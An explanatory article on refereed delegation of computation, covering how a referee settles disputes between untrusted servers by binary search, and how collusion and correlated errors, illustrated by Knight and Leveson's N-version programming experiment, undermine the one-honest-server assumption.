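# The at-least-one-honest-server assumption and correlated errors among provers

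## Refereed delegation and its guarantee with one honest server

Refereed delegation lets a weak computer hand a long computation to several stronger computers that it does not trust and still get the right answer, as long as at least one of them does the computation correctly. Cryptographers call this condition the assumption of at least one honest server, where a server is any party that carries out a delegated computation and reports the result. The assumption is much weaker than trusting a particular server, or even most of them. It fails when every server gives the same wrong answer, which is more likely when they all run the same code on the same chips. Proposals in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge rely on a similar assumption, and the two may be copies of the same model.

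Suppose a customer wants to run a program that would take months on their laptop. They rent two servers from different companies and send both the same program and input. If the results match, the customer accepts them. *Specular* (2022), a paper on blockchain design, explains that one of the servers is assumed to be honest, so an answer that both gave must be right. If the results differ, the customer knows that one server is wrong but not which, and running the program again on the laptop would take too long.

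The customer could instead hire a single server and demand a mathematical proof of the result. According to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022), producing such a proof took several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) keeps the second server and lets the customer, acting as referee, settle a dispute between the servers with little computation.

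### States, hashes and Merkle trees

The protocol treats a program as a sequence of states. A state is everything the machine holds at one moment: its memory, its disks, its processor registers. One instruction turns a state into the next one, and Nehab and Teixeira write this as $S_{i+1} = \mathrm{STEP}(S_i)$. The first state, $S_0$, contains the program and its input. The last, $S_t$, contains the answer. STEP has to be deterministic, so that any two machines that start from $S_0$ and follow the rules pass through identical states. (Neural networks on graphics processors often break this condition, because rounding can differ between machines.)

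A state can run to gigabytes, too large to send to the referee, so the servers send hashes instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. A good one is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. A server that sends the hash of a state is therefore committed to that state and cannot later pass off a different one as the original.

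The referee also needs to check a few words of a state without receiving all of it, which a Merkle tree makes possible. The server hashes each word of the state, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, serves as the hash of the whole state. To prove that an address holds a given word, the server sends the word and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The referee uses them to recompute the root and checks that it matches the original. For a state of $s$ words, the server sends $\log_2 s$ neighbouring hashes, or 27 for a gigabyte of eight-byte words.

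### Finding the disputed step

Suppose servers A and B have sent different hashes for the final state. They agree on $S_0$, since the customer supplied it. The referee's task is to narrow the stretch of computation between a state they agree on and a later state they disagree on.

The referee asks both servers for the hash of the state halfway along. If the hashes match, the halfway point becomes the new left end. If they differ, it becomes the new right end. Either way, the stretch is half as long, and the servers still agree at its left end and disagree at its right. The referee repeats this until the ends are one step apart. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who built a later system on the same idea, point out in *VerSum* (2014) that such a pair of neighbouring states must exist, because the servers agree about the start and disagree about the outcome.

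In this example of the search, the program runs for $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) steps, and server B alters a value in memory at step 700,000 but executes the remaining steps correctly.

| Round | State compared | Hashes | Steps left in the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | match | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differ | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | match | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | differ | 65,536 |
| 5 | 688,128 | match | 32,768 |
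| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 699,998 | match | 2 |
| 20 | 699,999 | match | 1 |

After 20 rounds the servers agree on state 699,999 and disagree on state 700,000. The referee, which has computed nothing so far, asks server A for an access log listing every word that this one instruction reads or writes, each with its Merkle path to the root both servers agree on. The referee checks the paths, executes the instruction on those words, and uses the same paths to compute the root after the new values are written. A wins the dispute if this root matches the one it claimed for state 700,000; otherwise B wins.

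The referee does little work and checks only one of the million or so steps. The search takes 20 rounds with two 32-byte hashes in each, or 1,280 bytes in total. If the memory is a gigabyte and the instruction reads four words and writes two, the access log contains 162 neighbouring hashes, about five kilobytes, and the referee evaluates the hash function 224 times.

A program of a million instructions is too short to be worth delegating, since a laptop finishes it in about a millisecond, but doubling a program's length adds only one round. Nehab and Teixeira tested their own version of the protocol on a program of 10,248,000,888 instructions, which calculated electricity bills for 100 households using ordinary Python and database software under Linux. A plain binary search over a program of that length takes 34 rounds. Canetti and his co-authors, who first stated the protocol for Turing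 machines, the textbook model of a computer, had already adapted it to ordinary x86 processors in Quin, a prototype for Windows programs that they ran on commercial cloud servers.

### What the guarantee says

If at least one server carries out the specified computation and follows the protocol, and the other servers cannot find collisions in the hash function, then the referee gets the correct answer except with negligible probability, whatever the other servers do. A guarantee that false claims will not be accepted is called soundness, and this one is *computational* soundness because it assumes that dishonest servers have limited computing power. A server that could find hash collisions could commit to one state and later reveal another.

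To prove the guarantee, let A be the honest server. A always reports the true hash, so any state the two servers agree on is the true state, including the left-hand state when the search ends. STEP gives exactly one successor for that state, and A has committed to it, while B has committed to something else. No valid access log leads from the true state to B's version, so B cannot win unless it has found a collision.

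B can send any hashes it likes, right at some points and wrong at others, and so influence where the search ends. The search may then miss the first false state, but the result is the same, because any neighbouring pair of states where the servers agree on the left one and disagree on the right one is enough to convict B.

"Honest" here describes what a server does, whatever its operator intends. A server with a faulty memory chip is dishonest in this sense even if its owner means well, and so is one that faithfully runs a program whose bug makes it depart from the specification. Van den Hooff and colleagues imagine a customer who has hired only operators they think well of but fears that an attacker has broken into one of the servers, or that someone has coerced its owner.

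The guarantee depends on three practical conditions. The honest server must answer before the deadline, because the referee cannot wait indefinitely. The referee's copy of STEP must be correct, since the referee uses it to decide every dispute. The referee must also know the right $S_0$, or the servers may agree on an answer to the wrong problem.

Let $t$ be the number of steps, $s$ the size of the state and $k$ the length of a hash. Nehab and Teixeira put the referee's work at $O(k \log t + k \log s)$, where the first term covers the search and the second the final check. Each server does $O(t + ks \log t)$ work. The honest server keeps a snapshot of the state at the left end of the current stretch and runs forward from there in each round, instead of restarting the program. Its reruns cover half of the program, then a quarter, then an eighth, and together amount to about one extra run.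 The rest of its work is hashing the full state once per round.

In the final check, the referee examines only A's access log. If the log fails, B wins without having shown anything. This is sound only because at least one server is assumed to be honest, so A's failure implies that B is honest. If both servers were dishonest, B could win with a wrong answer.

### More than two servers

With more than two servers, the referee can settle disagreements one pair at a time. It takes two servers that disagree, runs the dispute, drops the loser, and repeats this with the winner and the next server that disagrees with it. The honest server never loses a dispute, so it is still there when no disagreement remains, and its answer is the only one left.

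One honest server is enough even when all the others collude, because the referee never counts how many servers support an answer. Each dispute ends with the execution of one instruction, and the result doesn't depend on how many servers contradict it. Colluding servers can still cause delay. Canetti and colleagues' scheme for many parties, as Nehab and Teixeira restate it, searches for a step at which the remaining parties disagree, checks every party's access log, and eliminates those whose logs fail the check. Each iteration eliminates at least one party, so $p$ parties need at most $p$ iterations, but an attacker who registers thousands of servers can force the honest one to go through thousands of iterations.

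That is a serious problem on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone may join under any number of names. The referee there is usually a program on the ledger. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*, for example, gives protocols of this kind for two servers and for more than two. A simple knockout tournament among $p$ parties would take only about $\log_2 p$ rounds, but it fails because a dishonest party can lose on purpose. That party posts the correct final hash, which puts it on the same side as the honest server, then gives absurd answers during the search and loses the match for both of them.

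Nehab and Teixeira close this gap by requiring a larger commitment at the start. Each party builds a Merkle tree over the hashes of all the states in its computation, from first to last, and posts the root. Every answer in the search must be consistent with that root. *Dave* (2024), a later design in the same line, observes that a party that has posted the honest root can no longer deliberately lose the game by itself.

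In the test with the electricity bills, one honest party faced 300 dishonest ones. Some altered a household's data before the program read it, some altered it just after the program checked its signature, and some changed the result at the end. The honest party won in nine rounds. The tournament took 128 minutes with all 301 participants on a single 48-core machine. To keep the trees small, the parties at first recorded a hash only every $2^{24}$ steps, then added finer detail where a dispute required it. Even so, the honest party's computation time rose from 109 seconds to 250 on one core. The dishonest parties used variations on three scripted cheats, so the experiment is evidence about speed, not security, which rests on the proof.

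### One round, and the origin in refereed games

The search takes multiple rounds, with a new question after every pair of answers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a second protocol that needs only one round and no hash function. Its soundness is statistical, meaning that even a dishonest server with unlimited computing power has only a small probability of getting a wrong result accepted. However, this protocol covers only computations that a shallow and very regular circuit of logic gates can perform (log-space uniform NC), whereas the hash-based protocol covers any efficient program.

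Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, independently found a similar protocol. It encodes the values in each layer of the circuit as a low-degree polynomial and reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer below. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false polynomial will almost certainly be wrong at a point chosen at random. With a single server, the referee has to reveal its random points one at a time, after each answer, because a server that knew them in advance could tailor false answers to them. With two servers, the referee can send all its questions at once. One server receives curves that pass through the secret test points, the other receives points and lines, and neither can tell from its own questions where the referee will compare the answers. The dispute moves down through the layers to the input,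 where the referee checks a single value. For a circuit with $s$ wires, the error probability is $1/\log s$, which repetition can reduce. The questions have to stay private, which the hash-based protocol does not require.

Both protocols descend from complexity theory. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced refereed games, in which two provers of unlimited power argue before a weak verifier, one for "yes" and one for "no". A prover is any party that defends a claim before a weaker one, so a server in a dispute is also a prover. The prover defending the correct answer follows the rules, and the other may do anything. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that in one round such a verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. They also showed that with polynomially many rounds it can decide everything in EXP,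 the problems solvable in exponential time. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Koller and Megiddo with the proof that it can go no further. A verifier who questions a single untrusted prover can decide only the problems in PSPACE, and needs many rounds to do so, so an honest opponent adds power, at least in theory. Real servers have limited power, so refereed delegation adapted refereed games to make the honest prover's work practical.

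### Majorities, one honest server, and provers kept apart

The usual way to use several unreliable computers is to take a vote, which requires most of them to be right. Of five servers, a vote can tolerate two that give the same wrong answer, while refereed delegation can tolerate four. If all five give different answers, the vote has no winner, but the referee can still find the right one. Every pool with an honest majority contains an honest server, so refereed delegation makes a strictly weaker assumption than voting. Voting is simpler, though, because it needs no hashes or deterministic machine, and it also works for questions that nobody can break down into steps.

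Refereed delegation tolerates correlated errors, meaning errors that occur together more often than they would if each server failed independently, as long as they don't affect every server. Suppose that three servers take part and two run the same faulty release of some program. A majority vote would accept the faulty result by two to one. A referee would accept the third server's result, even if twenty servers ran the faulty release.

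Multi-prover interactive proofs, which Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced in 1988, protect against false claims even when every prover is dishonest. The verifier questions two provers separately and cross-checks their answers. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they may not communicate once the questions begin. If they could, they would act as a single prover and the cross-check would be ineffective. Refereed delegation lacks this protection against dishonest provers who agree, since it accepts any claim that both servers make. However, a customer who rents two servers over the internet cannot confirm that they exchange no messages. The hash-based refereed protocol needs no such confirmation, since it allows the dishonest servers to communicate freely.

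No protocol can establish whether any of the servers is honest. Van den Hooff and colleagues base their confidence that one is on the servers' independence, since an attacker who has broken into one server has not necessarily broken into the next. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes a system in which strangers check each other's computations for money. Its design does not assume an honest party, because a network of purely self-interested parties may not contain one.

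## How a wrong answer wins when no server is honest

The guarantee that Canetti and colleagues proved applies only if at least one server is honest. A server that goes wrong because of a bug counts as dishonest, even if its operator means well. If two servers are both dishonest, the customer may still get the right answer, depending on where each server went wrong and whether both went wrong in the same way.

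### One computation, three pairs of errors

For example, suppose servers A and B both run a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Step $i$ adds $i$ to a running total, so the total should be 45 after step 9, 55 after step 10 and 5,050 at the end. Each server makes one error.

| Errors | Answers reported | What the referee does | Answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both write 56 at step 10 | 5,051 and 5,051 | Nothing, since the answers match | 5,051 |
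| A writes 56 and B writes 57 at step 10 | 5,051 and 5,052 | Recomputes step 10, rejects both | None |
| A writes 56 at step 10, B writes 1,285 at step 50 | 5,051 and 5,060 | Recomputes step 10, rejects A | 5,060 |

When both servers write 56, their hashes match, so the referee accepts the answer. It could have recomputed step 10 quickly, but it looks for a step to recompute only when the hashes differ.

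The binary search compares states 50, 25, 12, 6, 9 and 10, and shows that the servers agree on 45 after step 9 but disagree after step 10, where A writes 56 and B writes 57. The referee adds 10 to 45 and gets 55, which neither server claimed. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) describes a referee that compares its own result with both servers' versions and can declare both losers. The customer then knows they have no answer and can hire a third server. A referee that examines only A's access log would accept B's wrong answer, 5,052.

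In the last and worst pair of errors, B is right until step 50, where it writes 1,285 instead of 1,275. The search passes through the same six states and again stops at step 10, where A has 56 and B has 55. The referee correctly rules for B on that step and accepts B's final answer, although nobody has checked step 50. The accepted answer is off by ten, while the rejected one was off by only one.

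Servers can also make errors at different steps and reach the same wrong total. If A adds one too many at step 10 and B adds one too many at step 50, both finish on 5,051, and a referee that compares only final states finds no dispute. Kong and colleagues have each server commit to a Merkle root over its whole history, so their referee would detect that the histories differ. It would then rule against A for the error at step 10 and accept B's total, which is also wrong.

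Adding more servers does not help if all of them are wrong. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapt refereed delegation to neural network training and note that if all $k$ servers, which they call trainers, are dishonest, the referee still proves $k-1$ of them wrong but accepts the incorrect output of the last one, having found no proof against it. If ten trainers make one error each, at ten different training steps, the referee looks for the first step at which two trainers diverge, so the trainer with the earlier error loses each comparison and the one with the latest error survives. The referee correctly rules against the other nine trainers but still accepts a wrong model. Its nine rulings are conclusive evidence for the survivor only if one already assumes that at least one of the ten trainers was honest.

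A wrong answer can also win where there is no sequence of steps. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) replaces the referee with a learner that must determine which of two machine-learning models is more accurate. In the simplest protocols, the learner draws sample points and asks both provers for the true value and the two models' predictions at each. If the provers disagree about any value, the learner checks one disputed value and then relies on all the figures from the prover that was right. If prover A has misreported point 17 and prover B point 400, the winner depends on which of the two the learner happens to check, and the winner's own error stays in the data. The paper's motivating example is protein prediction, where finding a true value may require purifying proteins and imaging them, so a learner would want to check very few. If both provers relied on the same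 miscalibrated instrument, the learner would have no disagreement to check.

### Settling one segment at a time

When the servers' errors fall in different places, the referee can partly remedy them by dividing the program into segments and settling the state at the end of each before the next begins, instead of comparing answers only at the end. Suppose each segment in the example is ten steps long. At the end of the first segment, A reports 56 and B reports 55. The referee recomputes step 10 and settles on 55, and both servers continue from there. At the end of the fifth segment, A reports 1,275 and B reports 1,285. The referee accepts A's value, and the computation ends on 5,050, although neither server was honest from start to finish.

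To see why this works in general, treat each segment as a short program of its own. The customer supplies the right state at the start of the first segment. If some server is honest during that segment, the ordinary guarantee gives the right state at its end, which is the starting state of the next one, and so on. Write $H_{ij}$ for "server $i$ is honest during segment $j$". The ordinary protocol needs

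$$\exists i\ \forall j\ H_{ij},$$

one server that is honest throughout, whereas settling by segments needs only

$$\forall j\ \exists i\ H_{ij},$$

some honest server in each segment, and not necessarily the same one.

The referee must keep the loser of a dispute, whereas the usual protocol expels it. If the referee expelled A after step 10, no server would be left to challenge B's error at step 50. A also needs the correct state before it can continue. B can send the state, and A can check its hash against the one the referee settled on. The state can be large. Arun and colleagues put the checkpoint of a neural network in training at many gigabytes, and they took around 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Their trainers already log checkpoints, which could mark the segment boundaries, but Verde uses them to find a divergence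 after training has finished. Every server would also have to wait at each boundary for the slowest one.

The referee still rejects both servers if they make different errors in the same segment. For example, if A writes 56 and B writes 57 at step 10, the referee rejects both at the end of the first segment, and the customer loses ten steps of work instead of a hundred.

The referee doesn't catch an error that both servers make. Both report 56 at the end of the first segment, the hashes match, and 56 becomes the starting point of the second. Shortening the segments, even to a single step, doesn't help, because the referee still doesn't recompute anything the servers agree on. Using segments makes matters worse in one respect, because a flawless server that joins at the second segment will start from 56, do every remaining step correctly and support the wrong answer, 5,051.

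### Collusion and correlated errors

Two servers may return the same wrong answer because they colluded or because a common cause made both fail. The referee receives the same hashes in either case, but the remedies are almost entirely different.

Researchers have treated collusion as a problem of incentives. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), Dong, Wang and colleagues consider a customer who sends one task to two cloud companies and compares the results. They estimate that typical firms would save 50% to 69% of their computing costs by moving to Amazon's cloud. Paying two clouds would therefore cost 62% to 100% of what a firm spends on its own machines, and paying three would cost 93% to 150%. They regard collusion as the biggest challenge when the customer can afford only two clouds.

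Kong and colleagues deter collusion by rewarding a server that betrays its partner. Suppose the computation costs a server $100, disputes cost almost nothing, and the customer offers a profit of $10. Each server gets $110 if the two reports match. If they differ, the winner of the dispute gets $220 and the loser gets nothing. Two colluders who skip the work and submit the same invented answer clear $110 each. But if B secretly does the work and reports the truth, B clears $120 and A gets nothing. Each therefore has a reason to betray the other, and Kong and colleagues prove that both servers report truthfully in every equilibrium. If two dishonest servers submit different answers, one of them still wins the dispute, and the referee's verdict may be worthless. The scheme relies on the same payments to keep rational servers out of that situation.

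The proof assumes that the servers cannot make binding promises to each other. Dong and colleagues show that servers could do so through a secret blockchain contract, under which each cloud puts down a deposit and forfeits it by breaking the pact. A large enough deposit makes betrayal unprofitable again. To counter this, they add another contract, under which the one cloud that goes along with the plan but reports it to the customer escapes punishment, and earns a reward if the other does cheat. Proposing a pact then becomes too risky for either cloud. They prove that rational clouds will stay honest under these contracts, given a trusted third party who can resolve disputes, and they ran the contracts on Ethereum for less than a dollar each in fees.

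All of these payments work by changing what a server chooses to do, but servers that share an unknown bug have not chosen to give a wrong answer. They have no pact to report, and B cannot earn the $220 by telling the truth, because B believes that 5,051 is the truth. In Kong and colleagues' mechanism, both servers run the same program, which the customer gives them, and running it again would only confirm 5,051. Each server does the full work, reports 5,051 and collects $110, the same payment a pair of honest servers would each receive. A fine would not help either, because under Dong and colleagues' contracts a cloud loses its deposit only if someone detects the cheating, and nobody has a reason to check when the two results match.

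Money might still help indirectly. The $220 goes to whoever is right when the other server is wrong, so an operator could profit by writing an independent version of the software and waiting for the common release to fail. Probably few would, because an independent version has its own bugs, and its operator loses every disagreement they cause. A bug in the common release costs its users nothing as long as everybody runs it. A cautious operator may well decide that the common release is safer, and the penalties would then make shared errors more likely.

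Using different software or hardware does not prevent collusion, since two companies that share neither can still agree to report 5,051. A customer has to worry about both collusion and correlated errors, so Arun and colleagues want a pool of trainers who are "unlikely to collude or suffer related faults". They give several trainers using the same data centre as an example of how related faults arise.

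### Errors in the referee and in the specification

So far the referee has always computed step 10 correctly. Suppose now that B is honest and reports 5,050, while A and the referee run the same faulty release, which adds 10 to 45 and gets 56. The search ends at step 10 as before. The referee recomputes the step, gets 56, and rules against B, so the wrong answer wins even though one server was honest. The theorem still holds only because it also requires a correct referee, which is easy to forget when the assumption is called "at least one honest server".

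A referee can easily end up using the same code as the servers, because its result has to match an honest server's exactly. Verde requires the referee and all the trainers to agree to the last bit, and Arun and colleagues wrote a library of operations, RepOps, to make that possible on different chips. They report no case in which the library was wrong. But if RepOps had a bug in its matrix multiplication, trainers who used it would agree with each other, and a referee that also used it would rule against a trainer who multiplied correctly by other means.

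A referee that has less to compute is easier to implement correctly. For an ordinary program, it needs a correct implementation of each machine instruction, which people can test thoroughly. For a neural network, it may need one for every operation in the model, and some of these operations are large. Arun and colleagues note that the parties can break an operation into smaller ones and continue the search inside it. They suggest this for a referee with little computing power, but it would also reduce the amount of referee code that could contain a bug.

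A mistake in the specification is harder to catch because every server can be honest and still return the wrong answer. Suppose the customer wants the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, but their program stops at 99. Every honest server returns 4,950. If a server corrected the slip and returned 5,050, the referee would rule against it for departing from the program. The same is true in Verde, where the customer supplies the model's structure, its initial weights, the training data and settings such as the batch size. If two trainers disagree about the structure, the referee checks which of them followed the customer's version, so a trainer who restored a layer that the customer had left out by accident would lose. Kong and colleagues start with a customer who has a question and a program that can solve it. Their mechanism gets the program run correctly, but the customer is responsible for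 making sure the program answers the question.

Whether a bug makes a server dishonest depends on what the customer specified. If the instruction was to run a particular program, its bugs are part of the specification. Servers that reproduce them faithfully are honest, and the referee won't accept a the result of a correct rival version, however many servers run it. If the instruction was to follow written rules that several teams have turned into programs, the same bug makes every server that runs the faulty program dishonest. A server that runs another team's program may then get the right answer, and the referee will uphold it if the referee's own code follows the rules.

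## The probability that every server is wrong

Refereed delegation's guarantee holds only if at least one server is honest, so a customer needs to estimate how often none is. The simplest estimate assumes that the servers fail independently. If each server gets a task wrong with probability $p$, then $k$ servers all get it wrong with probability $p^k$. Three servers that each fail once in a thousand tasks would all fail on the same task once in a billion.

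Some of those joint failures do no harm, because the referee can reject two servers that make different errors at the same step. If the referee and the specification are correct, the probability that every server is wrong is therefore an upper limit on the risk of accepting a wrong answer.

### A common cause

Suppose that one in ten of each server's failures comes from a cause that hits all three servers at once, such as a bug in a library they all use, and that the other nine are independent. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, and write $\beta$ for the fraction of failures that have a common cause:

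$$P(\text{all } k \text{ wrong}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^k.$$

With $p = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.1$ and three servers, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a billion. All three servers fail together on about one task in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding servers barely helps because it reduces only the second term. Going from two servers to three lowers the total by less than 1%. With three servers, $\beta$ would have to be about one in a million for a common-cause failure to be as rare as three independent failures.

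The model is crude because it gives no way to work out $\beta$ and assumes that each cause of error affects either one server or all of them. But a bug in a program that six out of ten servers run will affect those six.

### Harder and easier inputs

Servers can fail together even if they share no code and their programmers have never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that it is enough for some inputs to be harder to handle than others.

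A bug itself involves no chance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that a program that fails on an input will in principle fail on it every time, and that the uncertainty lies in which inputs arrive. Imagine everyone who might write a program to a given specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction of them whose programs would fail on input $x$. Two of these programmers, picked at random and working apart, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

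$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. The two programs fail independently on any single input, but not over the whole range of inputs, because one program's failure is a sign that the input was hard.

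Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 for independent coins.

The gap is much larger when failures are rare and fall on a few inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's software examples, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the hardest inputs make a tenth of the programs fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Here, two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and three programs about 29,000 times as often. Eckhardt and Lee were studying majority votes, and they calculated that it would take 17 of these programs to keep the vote's failure rate below one in a billion inputs. If failures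 were independent, five would be enough.

Adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable. If 60% of programmers would write a program that fails on a given input, a majority of nine programs will fail on it 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single program. All nine will fail only 1% of the time. A referee needs just one correct program, so extra programs help it on every input except those on which everyone's program fails. If all the servers run the same program, $\theta(x)$ is either 0 or 1 for every input, so a hundred servers are all wrong exactly as often as one is.

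### Why the correlation between pairs is not enough

The beta distribution, which has nothing to do with the beta factor, is a convenient way to describe difficulty that varies between 0 and 1. Take a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. The average server then fails on a tenth of tasks, and the correlation between any two servers' failures, $\rho$, is 0.5. The probability that $k$ servers all fail is

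$$E[\theta^k] = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{0.1+i}{1+i}.$$

The first server fails with probability 0.1. If it does, the task is probably hard, so the second fails with probability 0.55. If both fail, the third fails with probability 0.7. All three therefore fail with probability $0.1 \times 0.55 \times 0.7 = 0.0385$, compared with 0.001 under independence. If the first nine servers fail, the tenth fails with probability 0.91. All ten fail with probability 0.013, and it would take about 175 servers to reach the 0.001 for three independent servers.

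A common way to summarise correlation is the effective number of servers,

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging $k$ independent measurements divides the variance by $k$, but correlation between the measurements reduces that divisor to the effective number. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten servers count as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more servers can't raise the effective number above two.

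This correction is right for averaging the servers' answers or estimating their error rate. It can't give the probability that every server is wrong, because it uses only the correlation between pairs. The last three populations in this table all have $\rho = 0.5$, and so the same effective number, but they differ in how difficulty varies between tasks.

| Share of servers that fail on a task | One fails | Two both fail | Three all fail | Ten all fail |
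|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task (independence) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0000000001 |
| 55% on 18% of tasks, none on the rest | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.0005 |
| Beta distribution | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.0385 | 0.013 |
| 100% on 5.3% of tasks, 5% on the rest | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

Ten servers drawn from the last population are all wrong together more than 100 times as often as ten drawn from the second. The difference comes from tasks that nearly every server gets wrong, and it is hard to tell how many of those there are from the correlation between pairs of servers. Eckhardt and Lee likewise doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failure.

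### Deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programs come from one population and find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs developed by different methods. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ describe the difficulty of each input for methods A and B, then a program of each kind fail together with probability

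$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that half the inputs are of one kind and half of another. Programs written by method A fail on 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, while programs written by method B fail on 18% of the first and 2% of the second. Every program then fails on 10% of inputs overall, so two programs that failed independently would both fail on 1% of inputs. Two programs written by method A both fail on 1.64% of inputs, but a program written by method A and one written by method B both fail on only 0.36%.

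But nobody knows the covariance beforehand. Using a different programming language, for instance, may not make the hard part of a problem any easier. Popov and Strigini (1998) also point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that both models predict the average behaviour of a randomly chosen pair of programs, whereas a customer has hired a specific pair, which may be much better or worse.

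### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. Some engineers used only two programs and compared their outputs. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between the two programs disconnected the system that controlled the slats and flaps. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. As with two rented servers, the comparison could not detect an error that both programs made. The standard reliability calculations assumed that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

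Students wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program was meant to be part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and gave each of them 15 worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

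Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, which they estimated were equivalent to about twenty years of use. They compared 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If failures were independent, programs would be expected to fail together on only 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

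In their counts, a single program failed on an average of 702 of the million inputs. Averaged over every possible pair, both programs failed on 13 inputs, compared with 0.36 expected under independence. Averaged over every possible trio, all three failed on 1.1, compared with 0.0002 expected. Each extra program still made a joint failure much rarer. At most eight programs failed on any input, so a customer with all 27 would have had a correct one on every input.

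Some combinations were far worse than average. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, also failed on all 71. A customer who hired three servers to run those programs would be no safer than with version 7 alone.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other students tested for only one of the two. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

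One of Knight and Leveson's explanations for the shared failures, also found in Eckhardt and Lee's model, is that some parts of a problem are harder than others and different people get them wrong in the same way. Another is that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, debugging makes each program more reliable but makes the remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which another team had already used and which they had rewritten to remove ambiguities.

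### Objections and replies

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment. They called it a classroom exercise with a six-page specification, no prescribed development method and too few acceptance tests. Avizienis argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and Lyu also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

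Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly. They conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They also found no sign that the six-program experiment had tested for independence. Counting identical faults does not test for it, because two quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later gave a formal model of how this happens and concluded that minor changes to how programmers work would do little to prevent correlated failures.

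The best evidence on method comes from 20 programs that four universities produced for NASA, using a process close to the one UCLA recommended. Knight and Leveson report that the team that analysed these programs, which included Kelly, also rejected independence. This makes it hard to attribute the original result to careless students.

Joseph also objected that programs that fail on the same input with *different* wrong outputs can't win a vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job. That is clearly true of an aircraft, but a customer of refereed delegation loses only time if the referee rejects both servers. Many of the outputs in this experiment were true or false, though, so two programs that were wrong about the same output necessarily agreed.

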